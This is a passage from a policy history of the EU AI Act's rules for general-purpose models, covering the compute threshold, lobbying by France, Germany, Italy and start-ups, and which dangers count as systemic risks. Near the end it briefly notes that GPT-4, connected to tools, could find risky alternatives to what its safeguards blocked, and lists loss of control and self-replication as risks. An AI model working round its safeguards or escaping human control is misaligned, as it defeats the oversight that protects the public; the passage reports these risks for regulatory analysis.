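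The November draft would have required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it with standardised methods. The December draft required this only of providers in the systemic-risk tier, and added adversarial testing to their duties. This made compliance with the lower tier cheaper for small companies.

Nobody has publicly documented who lowered the number. The December text marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal v2", so Commission officials drafted at least one version and may have entered the figure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, offers only a probable motive, that the negotiators "likely" wanted to capture the most advanced models of the time.

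The compute figures are consistent with this motive. The law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a threshold above every known model would have been an odd test of those capabilities. The highest public estimate in late 2023 was 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, for GPT-4. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded GPT-4, and 10^25 is the highest power of ten that includes it. Any official who had seen the estimate could have arrived at 10^25 without help from a campaigner.

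The lower figure was also politically convenient. Hacker (2023) estimated in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* that only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and "perhaps one or two other models" exceeded it. European start-ups such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha would therefore have escaped the heavier duties at first. This gave frontier-risk experts a rule that covered the leading American model, with little downside for governments that wanted to protect their own companies.

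Frontier-risk experts and advocates can reasonably claim credit for the use of compute as the measure, because they recommended it before the presidency adopted it. The evidence that they chose 10^25 is much weaker. The Future Society had expected its top tier to include about ten providers, more than the threshold covered in December 2023. That month the organisation published a study of compliance costs that sorted models by compute, and Hacker relied on it. The study's figures were therefore in circulation during the last days of the talks, but no evidence links them to the final number.

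### Calculating a model's compute

Researchers usually estimate training compute from two numbers:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 comes from the work a model does on each token during training. Predicting the next token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The model then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

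Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is therefore almost four times over the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training data stays below it:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP

With that amount of data, a model crosses the threshold at about 107 billion parameters. The smaller model would also cross it if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

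The formula works best for the main training run of a conventional language model. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the calculation should include only the parameters in use. The Act also counts "cumulative" compute, a word negotiators added between the November and December drafts. Erben and colleagues point to Recital 111, which includes activities "intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment". They cite an estimate that later stages of training, which can be substantial, used about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

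A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the training time and the share of capacity used. Erben and colleagues recommend that the Commission require both calculations, since a large gap between them would suggest a mistake or a false report.

### Ways out of the tier and into it

The drafts of 28 November and 6 December already allowed providers to contest the presumption, and the final Act kept this option. Both drafts required the provider to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" did not pose systemic risks. The burden of proof therefore remained with the provider.

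The option becomes more useful as the technology advances. If a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model whose test results are far behind those of the leading models, it has crossed the threshold but can argue that the model no longer matches "the most advanced" ones. However, each case takes up the Commission's time, and the company has to comply while it waits for an answer.

A provider may have to notify the Commission before the model exists. Erben and colleagues argue that companies plan such expensive training runs in detail, so they normally know one to three weeks before the final run that the model will exceed the threshold. They suggest a first notice once the company has allocated the compute, followed by fuller notices after training and when the model is final. The early notice gives the regulator time to prepare but contains little information about risk, because nobody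 can test the model yet.

When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) describes the criteria other than compute as a response to criticism of compute. Stanford's preferred measure, market impact, thus remained as a secondary consideration. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation.

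The law is less clear about a model that is widely used but technically unremarkable. Recital 111, which the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) quotes, allows for systemic risk from high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Yet Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider whose model was designated for its reach alone would have a good argument for challenging the designation in court.

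### Criticism from both sides

Two days after the deal, Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, called the threshold too high and urged the Commission to cut it to 10^24 through a delegated act. The lower threshold would also have covered GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, which he thought already posed systemic risks. In response to the objection about cost, he cited The Future Society's study, which estimated that compliance for models of this size would cost roughly 1% of development costs. Hacker also wanted cybersecurity and adversarial testing for all foundation models, since smaller ones might help people create malware or carry out biological or chemical terrorism.

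Supporters defend the threshold as a first filter, which is a more modest claim than its critics often assume. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider compute the best available way to identify models that "deserve regulatory oversight and further scrutiny". Evaluations then assess the actual risk of those models. This answers Google's example of two models with equal compute and unequal safety. Both developers would have to test their models, and the more careful developer should find it easier to show good results. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that rules without such a filter would be "impractically onerous" and would punish start-ups.

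A compute threshold can still work as a filter if it catches some harmless models, but not if dangerous ones regularly fall below it. Google's points about distillation and efficient small models are therefore much more serious objections. The Commission's power to designate models is meant to cover such cases, but the Commission has to notice the model first, and a provider has no duty to report a model below the threshold.

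Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, also defend compute as a proxy. They list several reasons:

- it correlates with capability;
- a developer can estimate it before training;
- outsiders can check it without seeing the model's design;
- it focuses regulation on the companies with the most money.

They nevertheless recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, the number in the presidency's November draft, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably do not pose systemic risks. They think the threshold should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models and that the authorities should review it twice a year.

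This recommendation depends on what the threshold is for. Algorithms improve, so a developer needs less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. The threshold should therefore fall over time if the aim is to catch every model that can, for example, give useful help with a biological weapon, but rise with the largest training runs if the aim is to follow the frontier. Erben and colleagues describe both possibilities and favour the second, partly because regulators can examine only a limited number of models and partly because society may learn to cope with older capabilities.

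The Act supports either reading. Its definition of high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve, which favours a higher threshold. But Article 51 mentions "algorithmic improvements" as a reason for changing the threshold, and these favour a lower one. Hacker's concern about terrorism is also about a fixed level of ability. A model does not become less able to help a terrorist when a competitor releases a better one, although defences may improve in the meantime.

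Raising the threshold once would not solve the problem for long. According to the study, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, it increases tenfold in about a year and a half. The study therefore also considers a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run.

The study acknowledges that its own advice could quickly become outdated. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 use much more compute while answering a question, which a count of training operations does not include. Developers also generate training data with other models and update released models frequently, so it has become harder to say where the training of one model ends. These changes weaken the link between training compute and ability, which was the main reason for basing the threshold on compute.

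### Is the threshold out of date?

The number of models above the threshold grew quickly. In August 2024, Bommasani and colleagues counted eight from seven developers, using estimates by the research organisation Epoch: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, ByteDance's MegaScale, Mistral Large and two models from the start-up Inflection. Mistral's inclusion shows that the threshold spared European companies only briefly. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. The exact current number is hard to establish because many companies do not publish their training compute.

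The negotiators had made the threshold adjustable because they expected it to become outdated. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The threshold was still 10^25 that April, four months before the Commission could begin to enforce the rules.

Raising the threshold just before enforcement calls for caution, because companies that have spent months preparing to comply may object, and the change would release some of their competitors from their duties. Providers carry out the evaluations themselves, which limits the burden a larger tier places on the Commission. But the AI Office has to read the results, and supervising many much less capable models would leave it less time for the most capable ones.

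Changing the number would not satisfy everyone. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal article published by the law firm Cravath, questions whether operations are a useful measure now that laboratories can train sophisticated models with less compute than before. But it accepts the need for a clear line, because a qualitative test with many parts would create uncertainty and discourage innovation. The negotiators faced the same problem in 2023. Benchmarks have improved since then, but a developer still cannot run them on a model before training it.

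### Biology models outside the definition

Some models may escape the tier whatever the threshold is. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that work with proteins. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design new proteins, for instance for vaccines. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download.

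Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They call this judgement subjective and cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. Even if ESM3 were clearly dangerous, the systemic-risk duties would probably not apply to it, because they cover only general-purpose models.

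Whether ESM3 is "general-purpose" depends on whether many different tasks within biology count as a "wide range of distinct tasks". One recital supports a broad reading, since it attributes significant generality to models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The Commission's guidelines support a narrower reading, because they require a model to generate language, images or video and give models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose.

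The paper's argument about compute is weaker. Qureshi and colleagues state that even the smallest version used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the guideline figure for general-purpose models. But they also say it was trained on 771 billion tokens, which by the usual formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, well below the guideline figure. The larger number probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters, which the developer offers only through an online service with safety filters. The model that anyone can download may therefore fail to meet the guideline criteria on compute as well as language.

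The US order had set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained on biological data, a thousandth of its general one. EU negotiators adopted only the general threshold in their November draft. Annex XIII does list biological sequences among the types of input and output the Commission should consider, so somebody involved in the drafting had the problem in mind. But the Commission can apply Annex XIII only to models that already count as general-purpose. It could designate a chatbot that also designs proteins, but not a more capable model that handles only proteins, unless it revised its guidelines or the EU's Court of Justice read the definition of a general-purpose model more broadly.

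## The French, German and Italian push for self-regulation

In November 2023, while negotiators were arguing over which models should face heavier duties, the governments of France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. They lost on the central point, because the Act imposed binding duties on the most capable models, but it also provided for a code of practice, which partly met their demand.

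### How the talks broke down

The objections surfaced on 9 November in the Council's telecommunications working party, where national officials prepare digital laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, several governments, including France, Germany and Italy, spoke against any rules for foundation models. The next day, the Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting with the Council. Table.Media's *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023) reported that the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate.

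Kai Zenner, the adviser to Axel Voss, was among those who left. He told IAPP the following Wednesday that on the day of the walkout he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the interview, he was back to even odds that it would pass before the European elections of June 2024.

The three governments needed only one ally to block the Act in the Council, which Stanford CRFM still described as divided on 1 December.

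### What the governments proposed

The three governments set out their alternative in a non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which they circulated on 18 November. They called it "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing how a model works and its limits, which every developer of a foundation model would have to make available. The governments' examples of its contents were the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, or adversarial testing, for security.

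For everything else, developers would follow codes of conduct, which could draw on principles the G7 had agreed. A new governance body could write guidelines and check the model cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. There would be no fines at first. If developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches of the transparency requirements during an observation period, the EU could create a system of sanctions after studying the failures and the likely impact.

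Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron in Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023). The plan would have made model cards compulsory, and an outside body could have checked them, so other critics overstated their case. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* said the plan would exempt foundation models from regulation entirely, and Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) objected that nobody outside the companies would check anything.

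More seriously, the plan included no binding duty to reduce risks. A developer could have reported in its model card that testers had obtained help with a weapon, and then released the model anyway.

### The case for regulating uses

The governments mainly argued that the law should regulate applications of AI, because harm arises from how AI is used. The Commission had designed the Act this way in 2021. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, told TIME that rules for applications were the only enforceable kind and, in Europe, the only way to prevent "US regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve large American companies.

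The governments also opposed what they called "un-tested norms", a reasonable worry given the lack of agreed tests at the time. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2023), which was not lobbying for the start-ups, made a related complaint about procedure. It said that the Commission's original impact assessment had not considered any of these provisions, and that adding new ones during trilogues made "evidence-based, participatory policymaking" impossible.

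Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur who often criticises AI companies, disputed the idea that the rules had appeared suddenly. In *Meta's Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, he pointed out that the French government itself had proposed duties for general-purpose AI in May 2022. Both positions have some merit, because duties for these systems had been in the drafts for a year and a half, but the separate tier for the most capable models had been under negotiation for only a few weeks.

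The governments' economic argument was about keeping European companies competitive. Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, warned that very large companies could comply with rules that would overwhelm a smaller one such as Aleph Alpha. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement* (2023) reported that only 8% of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75% for 2030, and that barely 3% of the world's AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth at least $1 billion) came from the EU. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who was advising Mistral, predicted in a post quoted in The Innovator's *The EU AI Act's Endgame* that the rules would also cut European companies off from the best foreign models.

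The governments also wanted to avoid depending on American companies. The German state of Baden-Württemberg was already using Aleph Alpha's technology in its administration, and the federal digital minister hoped to do the same. If American companies were the only ones that could afford to comply with the rules, European authorities would have to rely on them for government software.

This argument was much stronger against the Parliament's June 2023 text than against the tiers, whose heavier duties would at first have applied mainly to American companies. But Mistral and Aleph Alpha were raising money to build larger models, so they could reasonably expect to reach the upper tier.

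### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, collected much of the evidence on how the two start-ups gained access to officials and politicians. Mistral was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees. Just over two months later, its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, between June and November, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat in August.

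O was unusually well placed to influence the French government. He had been President Macron's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022 and was now one of Mistral's owners. He also sat with Mensch on the government's advisory committee on generative AI. As a minister, O had said "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States. By October 2023, he was warning that the Act could "kill" Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that the French transparency authority had barred O from lobbying former government colleagues, and that French senators criticised the apparent conflict of interest.

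Some evidence suggests that this access affected policy. Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that the highest level of the state had made an announcement based on something he had said the week before. He did not say in the quoted post whether the announcement concerned the Act. The German evidence is more specific. In lobbying papers obtained by the group LobbyControl, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only applications of AI models, and the German government adopted that position.

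Larger industries wanted the same thing. Table.Media's *AI Act: Industry calls for new approach to foundation models* (2023) reported on 17 November, the day before the non-paper, that the main German and French business federations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators against the two tiers. Both governments already wanted to be seen supporting the start-ups. In June, Macron had announced €500 million for AI "champions", and in August Germany had promised to almost double its public funding for AI research to nearly €1 billion. An internal memo from the German economy ministry in April had recommended making the ministry more visible in AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage.

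Aleph Alpha's position was less consistent than the government's. In October, Andrulis said on a panel with Habeck that there was no need to regulate "foundational technology at all". But Aleph Alpha accepted tiers in principle in a statement it signed with the European AI Forum on 24 October. The signatories proposed documentation and internal red-teaming for all foundation models, and outside tests and audits for closed ones. Three weeks later, the German government was asking for less regulation than Aleph Alpha, the country's leading AI start-up, had endorsed in that statement.

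### The replies from researchers and smaller businesses

Frontier-risk experts and advocates responded within days. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Marcus and the former MEP Marietje Schaake signed two open letters, which Marcus describes in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos*. In one, dated 28 November and addressed to the German government, they warned that a law that left out foundation models would be "a historic failure".

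Like the signatories of the AI Now brief in April, they argued that only a model's developer can deal with its inherent risks. This counters the claim that harm comes only from applications. A recruitment firm can test its own product for bias, but it cannot remove dangerous knowledge from a model it rents. They also thought voluntary codes were not enough, because a single unsafe model could endanger the public even if every other company kept its promises.

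The letters also addressed the governments' economic concerns. The signatories estimated that binding rules would affect fewer than 20 developers worldwide, each capitalised at more than $100 million. They argued that the rules would protect thousands of European companies that used these developers' models and would otherwise become "liability magnets".

Bengio, The Future Society's president Nicolas Miailhe and others argued in *Le Monde* that compliance could serve as a "trust label" for European models. Marcus called Spain's proposed tiers the "obvious and correct compromise" because the largest companies would carry most of the burden. He listed dangers ranging from misinformation and bias to new bioweapons, and said he was unsure whether "runaway AI" was a real one. The letters therefore had supporters who disagreed about extreme risks.

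Other groups appealed to the governments on different grounds. The European science and democracy institute Atomium-EISMD (2023) wrote to Macron, Scholz and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, on 26 November. It warned that letting each company or sector make its own rules would create a patchwork that was harder to supervise and more expensive to follow. Amnesty International told the three countries to stop delaying human rights protections. The Mozilla Foundation suggested keeping the tiers but letting a small company or research non-profit with an advanced open-source model apply for exemptions from some duties.

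Not all smaller businesses agreed with the governments that claimed to protect them. The European Digital SME Alliance, with 45,000 members, wanted rules for foundation models, according to AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023). The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, sided with the three governments against the tiers but still asked for a clear list of minimum requirements for model developers. Many of its members built products on other companies' models, and it warned that without good documentation these firms would face legal risks they could not manage. Customers might then prefer the few developers rich enough to promise to cover their legal costs, which would strengthen the companies Europe was trying to catch up with.

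Control AI, a campaign group, also tried to show public support by commissioning a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Davies (2023) reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that more than two-thirds favoured regulating foundation models and more than 80% wanted the companies that create models to be legally liable for damage. Poll respondents rarely know the details of a law like this, so the results are weak evidence of whether they preferred two tiers to a code of conduct.

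### From a softer draft to the December deal

The Commission's compromise of 19 November, the day after the non-paper, kept the tiers but made the duties much milder. All providers would document their models with model cards, and providers of models that posed systemic risks would have additional monitoring duties. Non-binding codes of practice would explain how to comply, and the text did not mention sanctions. Two officials told TIME that the negotiators expected to work from this draft after discussing it on 21 November.

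The Parliament's team would accept a code but insisted on keeping binding duties. In a discussion paper from about 24 November, which Open Future quotes, the team argued that an approach based entirely on self-regulation "cannot produce safe AI systems". It wanted basic transparency for all general-purpose models, and binding duties on documentation, evaluation, red-teaming, cybersecurity and environmental standards for those with systemic risks. It offered to exempt research and prototypes.

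Thierry Breton, the French commissioner responsible for the Act, publicly took a similar position, saying that big technology companies and Mistral did not "represent the public interest". But on 27 November the Spanish presidency told MEPs that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

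The final trilogue began at 3pm on 6 December. Its first session lasted 22 hours, and Agence Europe reports that the negotiators had settled the rules for models by the time it ended. They resumed on 8 December and reached a deal on the whole Act shortly before midnight. The result for models was close to what the Parliament had asked for in November:

| | France, Germany and Italy | Parliament's negotiators | December deal |
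|---|---|---|---|
| All general-purpose models | Compulsory model cards | Binding transparency duties | Binding documentation and copyright duties |
| Most capable models | No separate tier | Binding evaluation, red-teaming and cybersecurity | Binding evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| Environment | No specific duty | Compliance with standards | Reporting on energy |
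| Codes | Main form of regulation | Acceptable alongside binding duties | A way to show compliance with binding duties |
| Fines | None at first | Not part of the November offer | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The governments' non-paper had proposed a code in place of legal duties. The deal included a code, but one that would help providers meet legal duties instead of replacing them. It therefore left much of the practical detail to whoever wrote the code.

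Others besides France, Germany and Italy wanted to leave such details for later. Google had asked in October for voluntary codes to play a large role, and in mid-November Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had suggested that the AI Office could work out some specifics after the law passed. Benifei saw delegation as a way to end the deadlock, though it was not the outcome he wanted.

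Start-ups that publish their models also benefited from the open-source exemption. Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023) concluded that open models below the compute threshold appeared to be exempt, although the final Act frees their developers only from the documentation duties. Open models with systemic risk get no exemption. This fits frontier-risk experts' concern that a developer cannot recall a dangerous model once anyone can download it, but Open Future and other supporters of open source had also proposed lighter duties for small projects and heavier ones for models deployed at scale.

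### Approval and the Microsoft agreement

EU governments' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. None of the three governments tried to assemble a blocking minority in the final vote, and their start-ups no longer gave them much reason to. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis called it "fine" and said "a lot of work" had improved it significantly "on the finish line". The German ministry responsible for carrying out the Act promised to do so with little bureaucracy.

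In late February, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would train and distribute Mistral's models on its servers. Critics saw this as a betrayal of the argument for European independence. Jacobin (2024) wrote that the deal had undercut the "David-versus-Goliath story" around the company. According to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, Mistral had been negotiating the agreement while lobbying to soften the law.

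Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft in breach of lobbying rules. The Commission said it would look at Mistral's partnership with Microsoft under competition law. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, who reported that people involved in the negotiations had noticed large American companies lobbying less towards the end, when Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

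The overlap in timing shows that Mistral had a relevant commercial interest that most of the officials it lobbied probably did not know about, but not that Microsoft directed the lobbying. Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules, and €15 million was less than 1% of its valuation of about €2 billion. The announcement came more than three weeks after the ambassadors' vote, too late for the governments to reconsider their support for the company.

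### Why binding duties survived

Observers disagree about who won, largely because they compare the deal with different starting points. Corporate Europe Observatory compares it with the Parliament's text of June 2023 and finds that most of the binding duties, such as checks on fundamental rights, were gone. Agence Europe compares it with what the three governments wanted in November and concludes that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". Both are right about the change they describe. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, takes a middle position and finds that the compromise took much of its substance from the Parliament and its structure from the Council, with some elements from EU laws on online platforms.

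In the Peking University undergraduate thesis *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, Wang (2025) examines why EU legislators resisted American technology companies until June 2023 and then gave way by December. Wang used process tracing, a method that reconstructs a decision step by step to test possible causes. Wang attributes the change to European start-ups, which had exclusive channels to their governments, seemed more credible as sources of technical information and shared the EU's interest in technological independence.

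Wang convincingly explains why the three governments intervened, but is less convincing about the final text. Wang describes the deal as merely encouraging self-regulation for most models, but every provider has some binding duties. The start-ups' lobbying helps explain why the law became lighter after June, but not why their governments failed to get what they had asked for in the non-paper. The idea that American companies had achieved nothing before June is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier success in getting a separate category for general-purpose models.

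The Parliament's bargaining position probably best explains why binding duties survived. The Act could not pass without the Parliament's consent, and its negotiators had already dropped their demand for equal duties on all models, so they had less left to concede. They could also offer concessions in other disputes. Dragoș Tudorache, the other lead negotiator, and Zenner both told IAPP that the disputes over models, police use of biometric identification and enforcement were linked and had to be solved together. The first session settled the rules for models largely on the Parliament's terms, and the Council got much of what it wanted on police and security in the second. This suggests an exchange, although neither Tudorache nor Zenner described one.

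The approaching elections made both sides more eager to compromise. Spain's presidency ended in December, and a new Parliament might have reopened the text after June. Tudorache called 6 December "the last date". But the deadline alone would not have favoured either side, since the governments could have used it to press the Parliament into accepting a code.

The timing suggests that the researchers' letters deserve little credit. The Parliament's team had written its list of binding duties by about 24 November, before Atomium-EISMD wrote to the three leaders and other researchers wrote to the German government. On 28 November, the same day as the second letter, the Spanish presidency circulated a draft that kept the compute threshold and already required providers to evaluate their models, despite what it had told MEPs the day before. The letters may have made it easier for Germany to give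 way in December, but no German official has publicly said so.

Advocates have a better claim to earlier influence. In September, The Future Society had recommended separate duties for the most capable models, before the Commission first proposed two tiers in the trilogue. By November, the Parliament could therefore defend a narrow set of duties for a few rich companies. These duties were much harder for the three governments to portray as a threat to European start-ups than the June text had been.

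## Which dangers count as systemic risks

The December 2023 deal required providers in the systemic-risk tier to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the scope of this duty depended on which dangers the phrase covered. The Act's articles name only broad areas of harm, such as public health and fundamental rights. Recital 110 gives examples, and the Code of Practice later specified which risks a company must always assess. Both include the main concerns of frontier-risk experts. Discrimination appears in the recital and in the first two drafts of the Code, but is not among the four compulsory risks in the final version.

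### Where Recital 110 came from

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December 2023 already contained an almost complete version of the recital. The recital begins with harms familiar to EU officials, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal or discriminatory content. It then gives a more unusual list, which the drafters attributed to "international approaches" and copied so closely from them that the sources are easy to identify.

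Most of the second list comes from the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code that the European Commission published on 30 October 2023. The G7 asked developers to test for seven kinds of risk, and the recital lists all seven in the same order.

The G7 list followed a similar one in the voluntary commitments that several AI companies made in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists five subjects for adversarial testing, often in the same words as the G7 list. The start-up Inflection AI wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the G7 code "builds on existing commitments", including those made at the White House.

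| Danger | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 | Recital, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Lower barriers to "design, acquisition, or use" | "design acquisition, or use", including by non-state actors | "design acquisition, or use", without the non-state actors |
| Cyberattack | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with a note that defenders can use the same abilities | Same, with the note | Same, without the note |
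| Use of tools | Control of physical systems | Adds interference with critical infrastructure | Same as the G7 |
| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves | Adds models that train other models | Same as the G7 |
| Bias | "bias and discrimination" | Adds harm to individuals and communities, and breaches of privacy law | Harm to individuals, communities or societies |
| Disinformation | Not among the five | Threats to democratic values and human rights | Same as the G7, reordered |
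| Chain reactions | Not among the five | Effects on an entire city or community | Same as the G7 |

The row on weapons contains the best evidence of copying. The White House put a comma between "design" and "acquisition". The G7 left it out, and the EU drafters repeated the mistake. The drafters could have decided independently to include biological weapons, but the shared mistake makes it likely that they copied the G7's wording.

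The recital's wording on loss of control comes from a different source, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU agreed to at a British summit on 1–2 November. Both texts contain the phrase "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue what people actually want.

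The declaration probably also influenced the definition of the tier. It describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities" of the most advanced ones, and the December text uses the same phrase to define high-impact capabilities.

Frontier-risk experts did not need to persuade the EU's negotiators to include these dangers, because governments had already accepted the wording elsewhere. Spain, which chaired the Council, had signed the Bletchley Declaration, as had France, Germany and Italy. Those three are also G7 members and had just proposed codes of conduct based on G7 principles, so they could hardly object to the G7's list of risks. According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the G7's digital ministers endorsed the package containing the G7's code on 1 December, five days before the EU text.

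It is harder to establish how the ideas reached the White House and Bletchley. A fairly small research field studied self-replication and alignment, and Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* called the G7 list "a tacit endorsement" of that field's controversial view that AI might threaten humanity as nuclear war does. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had been voicing similar fears. The ideas most likely passed from researchers to these companies, then to the American and British governments and finally to Brussels, though the shared wording proves only the later steps.

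The same diplomacy also helped people with other concerns. Bias came last in the White House list and took up a few words. The G7 governments expanded the entry on bias and added disinformation, privacy and human rights, and the EU drafters kept them all.

### What "specific" means

Recitals help courts interpret a law, but the definition in Article 3 is binding, and it changed after the December deal. The text of 6 December covered a risk only if it both had a significant impact on the market because of the models' reach and had negative effects on, for example, health or fundamental rights. The final Act requires only one of these, which makes the definition broader, but both versions also require the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.

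On a strict reading, a risk is "specific" to these capabilities only if weaker models do not pose it. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* applied this test to the risks OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4. These included bias, disinformation, help with weapons, cybersecurity and overreliance. Most were already known from smaller models, and self-replication was still hypothetical. The new risk was interaction with other systems, because GPT-4, when connected to other tools, could find risky alternatives to things its safeguards blocked.

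The strict reading would therefore exclude many of the harms that the recital lists. But if every serious harm from an advanced model counts, the word "specific" adds nothing to the definition. A middle reading would include risks that grow substantially as models become more capable. This clearly covers help with a biological weapon. Discrimination is a less clear case, since a more capable model may give less biased answers but be more likely to be trusted with important decisions.

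The recital supports both sides, because it describes systemic risks as increasing with both a model's capabilities and its reach. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points to a Commission study of online disinformation that combined two similar factors, so that the more dangerous the content was, the smaller the audience it needed to pose a systemic risk. By that logic, a model that helps one person make a virus could qualify, and so could one that slightly disadvantages millions of job applicants. The Act contains no such formula, so the Code's drafters had to choose which dangers counted.

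### The first two drafts of the Code

The Code's authors were independent experts appointed by the Commission. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), which came out in November, they listed six risks that every company signing the Code would have to treat as systemic:

- cyber offence, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
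- loss of control over powerful autonomous models;
- the use of models to automate AI research, which could make progress much faster and less predictable;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation, including election interference;
- large-scale illegal discrimination.

The fourth is not in the recital, although the recital mentions models that train other models. The draft lists self-replication only as a "dangerous capability" and bias only as a "dangerous propensity", either of which could lead to one of the six risks.

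Companies "may" identify further risks, such as major accidents or mass surveillance. The drafters acknowledged their uncertainty and asked for advice on what makes a risk systemic, which other risks to add, and what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed in December 2024 and listed five compulsory risks. It made automated AI research part of "loss of human oversight" and kept discrimination, giving two examples of how it might arise: many organisations could use a biased model for important automated decisions, or a model could pass its bias on to products built on it. The discrimination category excluded deliberate misuse and lawful expression.

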